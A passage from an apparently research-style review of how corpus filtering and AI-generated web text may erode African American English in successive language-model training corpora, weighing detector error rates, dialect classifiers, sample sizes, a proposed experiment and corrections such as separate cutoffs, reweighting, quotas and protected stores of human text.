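Both studies used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from the same summer, yet one reported 10% and the other 32.8%. Correcting for detection errors doesn't explain the gap. Bestvater and colleagues' set-up flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72% of AI pages, correcting for both kinds of error raises their 10% only to about 13%. The corrected figure would reach 32.8% only if the set-up caught fewer than 30% of AI pages.

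The two teams' estimates may differ partly because they prepared the pages differently. Bestvater and colleagues scored all the text on each page, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, which excluded 42% of the captured pages. They also used different cutoffs. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, any estimate from 10% to a third is defensible for English.

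Even the upper figure is far below the 90% that, according to Axios, a 2022 Europol report predicted for 2026. But Visokay and colleagues estimate that growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

These shares are low enough that human text still substantially protects a dialect. Even if 32.8% of each corpus were synthetic, the floor with an r of 0.7 would be 61% of the human share, compared with 70% if there were no synthetic text. It would be 47% if the generated pages contained no AAE.

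These estimates all describe pages before quality filtering, which could raise or lower the share of AI text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, so a filter that favours university and government sites would remove some of it. A filter that favours polished prose might keep more of it. AI text is also more common on the sites with the fewest links from other sites. These include personal pages and the sites of small local organizations, which also supply some of the everyday human writing in a crawl.

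### Synthetic text that developers add

Developers also generate text specifically for training, often with another organization's model. The Portuguese corpus in *Tucano 2 Cool* has about 320 billion tokens of web text and 9.3 billion tokens, just under 3% of the total, that the developers generated with Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models trained on a mixture of educational and synthetic text did substantially better than models trained on non-educational web text. Because the mixture was both more educational and partly synthetic, the comparison doesn't show how much the synthetic text helped.

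A.X K2's developers used their own models and other groups' open models to write new training data. The English web corpus they inherited comes from a project that also rephrases pages, so they may be training on synthetic text from several sources.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, presenting what its subtitle calls a fully synthetic recipe for training language models. A corpus built that way contains no human-written pages that could limit the loss of a dialect.

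When a developer uses another organization's model, successive model generations can come from different companies. Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether model collapse also occurs when many different models supply the text. Random quirks of different models might partly cancel out, but a shared bias toward standard English would not.

Counting synthetic tokens would also miss the influence of models that only rate web pages, as in LLM-jp-4's rescored corpus.

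### AI-text detectors as filters

A developer could try to remove machine-written pages from a new crawl, but detectors of machine-written text are not among the standard filtering steps for open corpora. Speed is one obstacle. In Visokay and colleagues' work, the detector Open Pangram processed about 30 texts a second. At that rate, a billion documents would take a little over a year on the same hardware, though a developer could split the work among many machines.

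The greater worry for dialect is that a detector might discard unusual human writing, a concern Jarvis and colleagues share. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey from before ChatGPT, warned that detectors might wrongly flag people from certain language backgrounds more often than others.

Newer detectors vary widely in their error rates on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's English cutoff to wrongly flag 1% of human text in a test collection. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A detector that does well on ordinary test text can therefore do much worse on other human writing. But the false alarms tended to occur on the same sites, so page templates may have caused many of them.

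Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, did far better. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. Open Pangram flagged 1,593 of the same pages.

Neither test looked at AAE separately, and the second probably included too few AAE pages to do so reliably. About three-fifths of its pages would have been wholly or partly in English. If AAE made up 0.18% of those, the sample contained only about 23 AAE pages. Even if Pangram 4 had correctly passed all of them, its actual false-positive rate for AAE could be as high as 12%.

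Short texts are a particular problem because much online AAE consists of posts and comments. In small tests by Dolezal and colleagues, the open detector Binoculars flagged 17.9% of human-written texts with 11 to 50 words as AI-generated. Pangram v3, which they chose for their main study, made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, but they tested only 20 human texts in each length group.

Binoculars flags text that is too predictable to language models, so it might be less likely to flag AAE. But Dolezal and colleagues found that although Binoculars could mostly separate human and AI writing in French, Mandarin and Spanish, it did so at different scores than in English. A cutoff chosen for mainstream English could also be wrong for AAE, flagging either too much of it or too little.

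A detector of AI-written text differs from the filters discussed so far because much of what it removes is synthetic text, which contains little dialect. It could therefore raise the dialect share even if it were biased against AAE. Suppose 32.8% of English pages are AI-written and none of those are in AAE. A detector that catches 72% of the AI-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of mainstream human pages would keep about 73% of all pages not in AAE. The AAE share would then rise as long as the detector wrongly flagged fewer than about 27% of AAE pages.

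If only 10% of pages are AI-written, the limit drops to about 11%. In both cases, wrongly flagging an AAE page still removes human dialect writing, even if the share goes up, and a poor detector does less to offset that loss. Based on Visokay and colleagues' model, Binoculars appears to have flagged human and AI web pages at nearly the same rate, so using it as a filter would remove human writing without noticeably raising the human-written share of the corpus.

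### How common each route is

Developers of open corpora commonly start from the raw crawl or from one existing filtered corpus, and some do both. Long chains of inherited corpora seem to be rare. Developers now often add synthetic text, but few describe training on it alone. Replacement, the regime in which a dialect disappears fastest, therefore poorly describes how these corpora develop.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models most people use, do not release the corpora behind their main models. They have described their data only in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed text and synthetic data. Outsiders can't tell whether the web text for a new model comes from raw pages or from a stored copy that has already been filtered. They also don't know the filters' cutoffs, how much of the text is synthetic, or how much dialect the synthetic text contains. If a company ran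 a new classifier over the same filtered copy for every model, the loss of dialect would compound without outsiders being able to tell.

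## Measuring dialect across successive corpora and models

A developer could not tell from one measurement whether a loss is compounding, even with full access to its own data. The shares that Deas and colleagues estimated for 12 corpora can't show this either, because those corpora are not successive generations of a single line. Testing for compounding would require measuring the dialect share of the text before and after filtering in every generation, calculating r from the two, and measuring the share in the model's output. A loss that recurs in each generation would indicate compounding, while a share that holds steady after one drop would be evidence against it.

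Because African American English (AAE) is rare in the data and the expected changes are small, the results depend heavily on how well the measurement method identifies the dialect. Researchers have used a classifier based on word choice, a detector of grammatical features, and the judgment of native speakers.

### Words matched to neighbourhoods

Dodge et al. and Deas et al. both used the tweet-based classifier from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016). Blodgett and colleagues matched each tweet to a census area, typically of 600 to 3,000 residents, and averaged the areas' racial and ethnic make-up for each user. They then fitted a model in which each of four demographic categories has its own word frequencies and each tweet is a mixture of the categories. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still get a low AAE score if its words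 are not associated with AAE.

The results agreed well with what linguists know about the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as *talmbout* for "talking about", and the model associated 30 of them with the AAE category. The habitual *be* was about 12 times as common in tweets by users aligned with AAE as in tweets by users aligned with White English.

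The model scores words individually and ignores their order. *She a teacher* contains three words that all English speakers use, so the missing verb adds nothing to the African American English (AAE) score. The model could therefore miss a page with AAE grammar and standard spelling, and could give a high score to a page with hip-hop vocabulary but no AAE grammar.

The word frequencies also date from 2013. *Brotha*, the one spelling that failed the check, seems to have passed into general use. If other AAE words have done the same since, mainstream pages will score too high. The classifier will also miss AAE words newer than its data. A developer comparing a 2016 crawl with a 2026 crawl could mistake either effect for a change in the dialect share.

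### Detecting grammatical features

To measure grammatical features, Deas and colleagues used CGEdit, which Masis, Neal and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties*. CGEdit trains a detector on small sets of nearly identical word sequences, only some of which contain the feature. If the feature is a missing copula, for example, a set might include *He on the five dollar* and *He was on the five dollar*. A program generates the variants from common word sequences in a corpus, and a person labels them. Masis and colleagues report that training on these sets raised the share of correct results among a detector's top 100 by 16 percentage points.

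De Timmerman and colleagues tested this detector on their 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers, which a linguist had labelled for five features. Its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 0.78, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 0.70. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because Masis and colleagues had developed it partly on the same collection of interviews.

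The detector would do much worse on a whole web corpus. If a fifth of the excerpts contained a given feature, the figures above imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. At the same error rate, if only one web page in 1,000 contained the feature, the detector would wrongly flag about 50 pages in a sample of 1,000 and have a 70% chance of finding the one real case. This is why researchers use it on text that they already believe to be in AAE. Even then, Deas and colleagues use it to measure trends across large sets of documents, not to judge individual texts.

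A missing feature is also weak evidence that a text is not in AAE. People may shift towards standard English with a stranger, but De Timmerman and colleagues' interviews were between acquaintances. Even so, 37 of the 100 excerpts contained none of the five features, and the habitual *be* appeared in only 14 of 500 turns. Finding a feature does not prove that a text is in AAE either. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020), which developed detectors for 22 features of Indian English, notes that many of them also occur in other dialects.

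The choice of features can hide dialect loss. Dunlap and McCoy picked seven features, partly because each was frequent enough in human text to give reliable estimates. That rule is sensible for comparing people with models, but a study of dialect loss that followed it would leave out the rare features that may disappear first.

Large language models can also act as detectors, and the best one in De Timmerman and colleagues' test beat CGEdit. But the results differed a lot between models. With a basic prompt, GPT-4.1 mini had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.92, so it flagged roughly 1.8 cases for every real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning and a prompt it had generated, flagged about 1.15. A team that switched from the first model to the second between generations would record a drop of more than a third in flagged cases even if the language hadn't changed.

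### What native speakers found

Deas and colleagues had their three native speakers check 1,054 texts that the classifier had labelled as AAE, taken from C4 with and without the word list. The speakers judged whether any part of each text contained identifiable features of the dialect.

| AAE probability from the classifier | Documents in this range | Texts in which speakers found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
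| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Most of the labelled documents contained no recognizable AAE, and the classifier was wrong most often when it assigned the highest probabilities. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. Such a list can consist almost entirely of words associated with AAE, whereas a real sentence in the dialect also needs *the*, *to* and other words that everyone uses. Blodgett and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem in tweets. The three AAE constructions they tracked were most common at probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 and became rarer above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter.

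A stricter cutoff would therefore make the selection less accurate. Weighted by the number of documents, the rate is about 42% for scores above 0.5 but only 30% for scores above 0.8. Deas and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.8 to select documents for their test of 16 filters. If the classifier did as badly on RedPajama-v2, most of the documents selected as AAE had no AAE features, and the gaps in filter scores partly reflect how filters treat keyword lists and pages about rappers.

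The estimates of AAE's share in each corpus are also uncertain, and their errors are not all in the same direction. The speakers saw only texts that the classifier had labelled as AAE, so their judgments can't be used to estimate how much AAE it missed. The table also covers at most about a fifth of the C4 documents that the classifier labelled as AAE. In the rest, AAE was the most probable category but had a probability below 0.5.

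For C4's word list, the error probably makes the loss look smaller than it was. The speakers found AAE more often in the labelled documents that the list had removed than in those it had kept, so the r for real AAE is probably below 0.68.

Native speakers can also recognize imitations, which neither program can do. Of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and the others included marketing posts by companies. The speakers also identified a passage in Hawai'i Creole that the classifier had counted as AAE.

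Native speakers' judgments also have limits. They agreed well on whether a text contained AAE features (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and fairly well on whether a native speaker had written it (0.62). But these figures are based on an average of about 40 shared texts, with the four possible answers reduced to two. On the original four-point scale, agreement on whether a native speaker had written the text was only 0.10. In an earlier study that Deas and colleagues cite, judges rated 21% of AAE texts written by people as unnatural or probably not human. Native speakers also can't read enough of a web corpus to find a dialect that makes up 0.01% of it, so a program still has to choose which texts they see.

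### How false positives distort a trend

A filter may remove keyword lists and conversations in AAE at very different rates, so the classifier's mistakes may make up a different proportion of its results in each generation. Those mistakes would then not cancel out in a comparison between generations.

Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 documents as AAE, but only 420 are actually AAE and the other 580 are lists of names and search terms. A new spam filter then removes 90% of the lists and none of the AAE. The count falls to 478, which looks like a loss of about half the dialect.

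The opposite error is more dangerous. In the next table, real AAE falls by 30% in each generation while the number of lists stays the same. The starting precision comes from Deas and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

| Generation | Real AAE documents | Documents labelled as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 294 | 874 |
| 3 | 144 | 724 |
| 5 | 71 | 651 |
| 10 | 12 | 592 |

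In this example, 97% of the dialect has gone. A researcher who saw only the last column would instead conclude that the share had dropped and then levelled off at about 60%, as expected when retained human text limits the loss.

To measure the loss accurately, native speakers would have to check a fresh sample of the documents that the classifier labels as AAE in every generation. They should see texts from all the generations in random order, without knowing which generation each came from, so that they judge them all by the same standard. They should also read some documents that the classifier didn't label as AAE, from sources likely to contain it. If the surviving AAE has fewer dialect words, the classifier will miss more of it in each generation, and the loss will look larger than it is.

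### Marker lists that overlap with the training data

Counting dialect words or features from a fixed list, instead of using a classifier, can mislead if someone also used the list to build the training data. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) demonstrated this with Korean regional dialects. Licences prevent researchers from redistributing the main collections of Korean dialect speech, so Han tested how well synthetic data could replace them. A program turned standard Korean sentences into dialect by swapping in regional word forms and endings, known as markers.

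Han trained copies of the same model on real or synthetic examples and calculated a recovery rate:

recovery = (synthetic-trained score − untrained score) / (real-trained score − untrained score)

Recovery of 100% means that synthetic examples helped as much as real ones. With 26,600 synthetic examples, recovery was 72.4% when Han compared the output with what Korean speakers had said. It was 119.3% on a test that checked the output for markers of the requested region, but the program could produce every marker on the scoring list.

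In the main experiment, Han withheld a fifth of the marker types from the program, trained a model on the resulting text and scored it only on the withheld markers. The comparison model also had 8,600 examples, but its training text could include all the markers.

| Measure of recovery | All markers available | A fifth withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of dialect, by withheld markers | 91.8% | 8.1% |
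| Match to the requested region, by withheld markers | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Understanding dialect sentences | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to human dialect sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The model had learned the forms it was given but hardly generalized to the rest. Yet none of the three measures that don't use the marker list fell. In another test, Han kept the same models and output and changed only the scoring list. Median recovery rose from −54.8% when the program could produce none of the listed markers to 84.8% when it could produce all of them.

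The main comparison used one training run per condition, about a third of the source sentences differed between the two conditions, and no human judges rated the output. However, a second synthetic sample gave a similar result of 8.4%, and ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Han's study covers a single round of training, so it isn't evidence about compounding, but the same problem could affect anyone who tracks a dialect over several rounds. Suppose a developer finds AAE pages by searching for *finna*, *ain't* and the habitual *be*, adds them to each new corpus, and monitors the dialect by counting those same forms. The count could stay steady while every feature outside the list disappeared. The same flaw would arise if the developer used the tweet-based classifier both to select pages and to measure their share. A better check would measure the dialect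 with markers that were set aside from the start and never used to select, generate or filter text.

In Han's results, the count of withheld markers collapsed without any loss of comprehension, so a falling marker count doesn't by itself prove that a model understands a dialect less well.

### How many documents a measurement needs

If a dialect makes up 0.01% of a corpus, a random sample of a million documents will contain about 100 in the dialect, give or take 10. The difference between two such samples includes the error from both, so a drop from 100 documents in one generation to 85 in the next could easily be chance.

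The table shows about how many documents a researcher would need from each of two generations for an 80% chance of detecting a loss at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation assumes that the researcher can recognize AAE without error.

| Loss between the generations | AAE documents needed in each sample | Total documents if AAE is 0.18% | Total documents if AAE is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
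| 30% | 150 | 82,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10% | 1,500 | 830,000 | 15 million |
| 5% | 6,100 | 3.4 million | 61 million |
| 1% | 156,000 | 87 million | 1.6 billion |

Losses that accumulate are easier to detect over a longer period. Five successive losses of 5% compound to 23%. If a dialect starts at 0.01% of documents, a researcher could detect that loss by comparing about 2.7 million documents from the first generation with the same number from the last. The researcher would also need to measure the generations in between to tell whether the loss was gradual or happened all at once.

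False positives make larger samples necessary. At the 42% precision found above, a classifier that found 100 real AAE documents would also mislabel about 138 others as AAE. A 30% loss of real AAE would then lower the total from 238 to 208. That drop is only about 1.4 times the typical random error, compared with 2.3 times for a perfect classifier.

Real corpora also tend to store similar pages together, so a sample drawn from only a few files gives a less precise estimate than a random sample of the same size. If the AAE documents that Deas and colleagues counted in RedPajama-v2 had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 0.3% of the estimate. The published margin is 50%, presumably because some files contained far more AAE than others. A developer should therefore draw documents from many files and treat the figures in the table as minimums.

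### An experiment to separate the four accounts

A controlled experiment could avoid some of these problems by starting with text whose dialect is already known. Researchers could combine interviews, posts and lyrics by AAE speakers with mainstream text of the same genres, so that a filter's preference for one genre wouldn't be mistaken for a penalty on dialect. They could make AAE 1% of the starting corpus. With 50,000 documents per generation, the number of passages that Guo, Wu and Yiu used, about 500 would be in AAE, enough to detect a loss of around 17% between two generations. Since models may learn a rarer dialect less well, a larger version should start at 0.01%.

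The experiment needs six conditions, with the filter on or off under each of replacement, accumulation and a constant fraction of fresh human text. In each condition, the researchers would train a new model from scratch at every generation, for at least five generations, because a pretrained model might already have been trained on AAE. Running each condition three times would show how much the results vary by chance. This would take at least 90 training runs, which is feasible with small models. When the filter is off, the researchers should discard the same number of documents at random, so that a difference in corpus size can't explain the result.

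The filter should include language identification. Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular identifier, langid.py, classified 13.2% of AAE-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of White-aligned ones. These rates alone give an r of about 0.94. They also checked 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had classified as non-English, and only three were clearly in another language.

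The next table shows the dialect share that would remain after five generations under three possible causes of loss, as a percentage of the share in the original human text. The values are invented for illustration. When the filter is on, it applies to all text, including the initial human text. In the fresh-text condition, half of each corpus is new.

| Cause of the loss | Filter | Replacement | Accumulation | Half fresh human text |
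|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes 30% of the dialect every time | On | 12% | 44% | 54% |
| Filter removes 30% of the dialect every time | Off | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter removes 30% of the original dialect and nothing later | On | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Filter removes 30% of the original dialect and nothing later | Off | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Models write 30% less dialect than they learned from | On or off | 17% | 63% | 77% |

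An experiment that used only replacement with the filter on could hardly distinguish a compounding filter (12%) from models that underproduce dialect (17%), but the unfiltered condition separates them clearly. Comparing the columns would test whether human text limits the loss, whatever its cause. Several causes would probably operate together, so the researchers should also calculate r and m in every generation. Filtering compounds if r stays near 0.7, whereas a rise towards 1 means that the filter caused most of its loss in the first round.

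The share alone would not show whether AAE documents were losing features of the dialect. The researchers should also report how often each grammatical feature appears in those documents, including features they had set aside, and have native speakers judge whether the text is natural.

Researchers should test comprehension separately, by asking each model the same questions about passages in African American English (AAE) and in mainstream English. People should write the AAE versions, because versions generated by rule could make a model seem to understand the dialect better than it does. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which adding AAE features by rule lowered models' scores on reasoning tasks much less than rewriting by people did.

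No published study appears to have measured a dialect over repeated rounds of filtering and training. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not filter, and Le and Guo, Wu and Yiu tested filters only on purely synthetic text. None of them tracked a dialect. Deas and colleagues measured African American English, but not over a chain of models trained on one another's output.

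## Quotas, reweighting and reserved human text

Developers can try to correct the loss before such an experiment is done. They can change a filter's cutoffs, give more weight to the dialect documents that pass it, set a quota for each corpus, or keep a store of human dialect text. These changes act at different stages between collecting raw pages and training the next model, so one that prevents dialect loss during filtering may do nothing about loss that occurs when a model generates text.

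### Separate cutoffs for dialect text

The most direct remedy is to use separate cutoffs for AAE and mainstream documents. In the earlier example with bell curves, AAE documents scored half a standard deviation lower on average, and a common cutoff kept half of the mainstream documents but 31% of the AAE ones. If the developer lowers the cutoff for AAE by half a standard deviation, half of each group passes and r is 1. With 1,000 AAE documents in a pool of 100,000, this adds about 190 documents to a corpus of roughly 50,000.

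Even with a strict filter, a dialect quota adds only a small share of lower-rated text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about one in 27 of FineWeb's documents but only one in 840 of its AAE documents. Keeping the top one in 27 of the AAE documents would have raised their number from 16,000 to about 480,000. The classifier would have rated the added documents as less educational, but they would have made up only about 0.03% of the corpus.

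But the developer has to know which documents are in AAE, and the available labels are unreliable. If a program recognizes only 60% of the AAE documents in the bell-curve example, the higher cutoff still applies to the rest, and r is about 0.85. The lower cutoff would also let in more of the lists of rappers' names that the usual classifier mistakes for AAE.

A lower cutoff also favours AAE documents that use few features of the dialect. Suppose again that half of the AAE documents are of this kind and score 0.2 standard deviations below mainstream text, while the other half use the features throughout and score 0.8 below. The lower cutoff keeps 62% of the first group and 38% of the second. Overall r is 1, but it is only 0.76 for the second group.

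Word lists have no cutoff to lower, so removed documents have to be readmitted instead. C4's list kept about 92% of non-AAE documents, and its builders would have had to readmit about 133,000 of the 166,000 AAE documents it removed to match that rate. Some of those documents are abusive, though Deas and colleagues found that many of the inappropriate texts the list missed contained listed words that the writers had respelled or partly hidden with asterisks.

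Native speakers could decide which pages to readmit, but they may not agree. The three speakers in the study hardly agreed on whether a text was appropriate (a kappa of 0.19) or stereotyped (−0.02). A developer would need several reviewers for each page and a rule for handling disagreements.

### Weighting by 1/r

A developer can leave the filter unchanged and give each surviving dialect document a weight of 1/r, either by repeating it or by making it count for more in training. At r = 0.7 the weight is 1.43, so 700 surviving documents count as 1,000. For a strict educational filter with an r of about 0.03, the weight is about 30.

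Giving FineWeb-Edu's 16,000 AAE documents a weight of 30 would restore the dialect's share but not its variety. They would count as roughly 480,000 documents, the number a separate cutoff would have provided, but the model would train on the same 16,000 texts about 30 times each. It could memorize some of them without learning to use the dialect in new sentences.

Weighting can't restore a form that has disappeared, because there are no examples left to weight. Suppose a construction appears in 1,000 of FineWeb's AAE documents, and each has the average one-in-840 chance of passing the educational classifier. There is about a 30% chance that none of them passes and the next model has no example to learn from. If one passes, weighting turns it into about 30 copies of the same sentence.

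The weight also has to match the true r, because errors compound. If a developer assumes an r of 0.7 but the filter's actual r for AAE is 0.6, each round of replacement still removes about 14% of the dialect, and 21% remains after ten rounds. If the actual r is 0.8, the dialect's share rises almost fourfold over the same ten rounds.

Even with accurate weights, reweighting amplifies whatever text the filter has kept, and much of the supposed AAE in web corpora poorly reflects how people speak. Deas and colleagues compared C4's AAE documents with a collection of hip-hop lyrics. About 12% of the documents shared a run of eight tokens with a lyric, as did nearly 15% in the version of C4 without the word list. These figures are probably too low, because no collection contains every song. Lyrics are real AAE, but they are often a performance and provide little evidence of how a speaker would ask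 a chatbot a question.

Imitation is a larger problem. Native speakers found AAE in about 42% of the labelled texts they checked, and thought only about half of those were by native speakers. So only about one in five documents labelled as AAE was probably written by an AAE speaker. Giving labelled documents more weight would repeat the machine-written imitations and marketing posts along with the authentic texts.

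Giving every African American English document the same weight would preserve any imbalance among the dialect's features. Deas and colleagues found, for example, very little use of negative inversion, as in *can't nobody*, or of plurals without *-s*, as in *ten dollar*, although both are fairly common in speech.

### Quotas for each generation

A quota fixes the dialect's share instead of multiplying it. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 AAE documents in every corpus of a million. If filtering leaves 7,000, the developer has to find 3,000 more, perhaps among lower-scoring pages or in a different source. The developer doesn't need to know what caused the shortfall, so a quota works equally well whether filters remove the dialect or models write too little of it. A quota also corrects errors from earlier corpora, because each new corpus has to meet the same target.

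Wyllie and colleagues tested a form of quota on images. They based it on algorithmic reparation, an idea from Davis, Williams and Yang that developers should use machine learning to redress past discrimination, even if that means distributing benefits unequally. Their method, called STAR, builds each training batch in the following steps:

1. Draw a pool of images somewhat larger than the batch, by 25% in most of the experiments.
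2. Use classifiers to assign each image to a category, such as "male and attractive".
3. Fill an equal quota for each category from the pool.
4. If a category runs short, fill the remaining places at random from the rest of the pool.

The researchers applied the quotas to the training batches of either the image generators or the classifiers trained alongside them. Applying them to the generators usually worked better. Without any correction, men had disappeared from the celebrity photographs. Quotas improved the balance of men and women but never made it even. In the house-number images, the quotas increased the minority colour group's share and kept the two digit ranges close to their original 60:40 split.

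Quotas for the generators reduced accuracy on the celebrity photographs and the handwritten digits. On FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by race, the first generator produced too few faces from most of the racial groups to fill the quotas. Like weighting, sampling from a model's output can't recover what the model no longer produces. Wyllie and colleagues also warn that choosing minority examples more often exposes them to more rounds of generation, which could speed up their deterioration.

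For a rare dialect, the size of the pool matters most. If the pool is 25% larger than the batch, a developer who takes every example of the dialect can raise its share by at most 25%. AAE's share could rise from 0.18% to about 0.23%, far short of an equal quota. That increase would offset an r of 0.8, but offsetting an r of 0.7 would require a pool 43% larger than the batch, and an r of 0.03 would require one more than 30 times the size of the batch.

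Developers can also meet a quota with poor text. If they fill it with model-written AAE, and each generation contains 10% fewer habitual *be*s than the last, only 35% of them remain after ten generations, even though the number of AAE documents hasn't changed.

### A protected store

Developers could instead set aside a collection of human AAE text and add it to every corpus, exempt from all filters. Suppose the store makes up a fraction f of each corpus and the rest is filtered output from the previous model. The dialect share then settles at

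f / (1 − rm(1 − f))

With a store of 0.1% and an r of 0.7, the AAE share is about 0.33% if models reproduce the dialect faithfully (m = 1) and 0.15% if they write it half as often. Even if models write no AAE, the share can't fall below 0.1%. Ordinary human text sets a similar floor, but if 1% of it is in AAE, it would have to fill 10% of the corpus to supply as much dialect as the 0.1% store.

A reserve of everyday speech built today would be small. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) is one of the main collections. Dunlap and McCoy used 272 of its interviews, which contained 109,234 sentences and about 6.5 million characters after cleaning. At four characters per token, that is around 1.6 million tokens. For the interviews to make up 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, a developer would have to repeat them more than 600 times.

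Web pages could make the reserve of human text much larger. If FineWeb has about 13 million documents labelled as African American English, and 42% of them really contain it, as in C4, then more than five million are available. Many would be lyrics or imitations, so someone would have to sort them.

The store would also need new material. The CORAAL speakers were born between 1890 and 2005, and their interviews can't show how the dialect changes from now on. Without updates, each new model would learn an older form of AAE from the store.

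### How the corrections compare

The table uses invented values to compare the corrections after ten rounds of replacement. The dialect starts at 1% of the text, and the figures are percentages of that starting share. The developer applies the same correction in every round and has perfect dialect labels.

| Correction | Filter removes 30% every time | Filter removes 30% once | Models write 30% less dialect, no filter |
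|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 70% | 3% |
| Separate cutoffs | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Fixed weight of 1.43 | 100% | about 2,000% | 100% |
| Quota of 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Store of 0.1% | 35% | about 170% | 35% |

Separate cutoffs correct the filter in both cases, but have no effect if the models cause the loss. The fixed weight does great harm in the middle column, where it keeps increasing the dialect's share after the filter has stopped reducing it. A developer who weights documents should therefore measure r in every round. Adding text from the store also overshoots the original share there, though more slowly. The developer could prevent this by adding only enough text to reach that share.

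Developers have less dialect loss to correct if they keep adding human text. If half of each corpus is fresh human text, the share of African American English (AAE) would fall no lower than 54% of its original level. Separate filter cutoffs for the human text alone would raise that minimum to 77%, even if the filter kept removing 30% of the generated AAE.

### Selection by conflicting preferences

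Falahati and colleagues propose a different way to stop selection from eliminating minority text. In their scheme, developers switch at random between two rewards that favour different things, using R₁ with probability q and R₂ the rest of the time. When each choice is among many samples, the rule is

next p(x) = current p(x) × [q × e^R₁(x) / (average of e^R₁) + (1 − q) × e^R₂(x) / (average of e^R₂)]

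Suppose AAE speakers design R₁ to favour good AAE, and R₂ is an ordinary quality score that favours mainstream text. Each time the developer uses R₁, AAE gains ground that it lost under R₂. Falahati and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the output settles into a mixture of the text that each reward prefers. If the share favoured by R₁ settles down, it must lie between

(q − κ₁) / (1 − κ₁) and q / (1 − κ₂)

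Here κ₁ is leakage, or how much R₁ also rewards the text that R₂ prefers, and κ₂ is the reverse. Leakage shrinks exponentially as the gap in reward grows, and is about 0.05 at a gap of 3. If the developer uses R₁ 10% of the time and both gaps are 3, AAE ends up as between 5.3% and 10.5% of the output, whatever its initial share.

The guarantee of survival holds only if q, the fraction of the time R₁ is used, is larger than the leakage κ₁. This is hard to satisfy for a rare dialect. To keep AAE near 0.18% of the output, a developer would use R₁ 0.18% of the time, so κ₁ would have to be below 0.0018. That requires a reward gap of more than 6.3.

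The other assumptions also matter for AAE. The first model must already produce some of the text each reward favours, so this method can't restore a lost dialect either. The two kinds of text must not overlap, and the share of everything else must shrink in every round. A page with light AAE features might score fairly well under both rewards, so its share might not shrink. Falahati and colleagues say such a compromise should count as a separate favoured region, but light AAE could then survive while denser AAE died out.

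For minority preferences, their experiments are less encouraging than the theorem. They retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, using two rewards that favoured different classes of picture, and measured the entropy of its output across the ten classes. Entropy is 0 if all the output is in one class and 2.3 if it is spread evenly over all ten. It was 1.10 with two rewards used equally often and 1.69 with five. When they used one of the two rewards only 30% of the time, entropy fell to 0.036, which means nearly all the output was in a single class. A 30:70 split between two classes would give 0.61.

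Falahati and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 with two preferences about how long its texts should be. The further apart the preferred lengths were, the more varied the lengths of its texts stayed. Length is easy to score with a word count, but nobody has built and tested an equally reliable reward for good AAE.

### Labels, marker counts and a cap on synthetic text

Zaghouani offers 12 guidelines for using language models to build dialect dictionaries and corpora. They make human text the main material and require native speakers to review anything a model has helped to produce. Each synthetic item should carry a label that records which model wrote it, when, and from what prompt. Builders should store these items apart from human text, and keep the original spelling of every human text even if they also make a standardized version.

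Under the guidelines, builders should also compile a list of dialect markers with community help and compare how often the markers appear in successive releases. A significant decline should prompt a manual review. Function words and verb forms need particular attention because a model can easily replace them with their standard equivalents. For AAE, these would include the habitual *be* and the missing copula. Builders would have to keep some markers out of the selection process. Otherwise, the scores could reflect the marker list used to make the training text, as Han found with Korean dialects.

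For large projects, Zaghouani suggests capping synthetic content at, for example, 20%. If r is 0.7 for all text and models copy the dialect share faithfully, this cap would keep the dialect at about 65% of its human share, close to the 70% it would have with no synthetic text. But the cap doesn't reduce the loss caused by the filter itself. If r is 0.03, the dialect would keep only 2.4% of its human share under the cap and 3% with no synthetic text.

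A cap is also hard to enforce on web text, because most pages have no label showing whether a person or a model wrote them. The highest recent estimate is that models wrote or edited almost a third of the English pages in a crawl. A developer would need a detector to get that share below 20%, and the detector might discard dialect.

None of this has experimental support yet, and Zaghouani calls for trials that compare dialect loss with and without some of the measures. The 20% figure is an example and is not based on any measurement of when dialects begin to decline.

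### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

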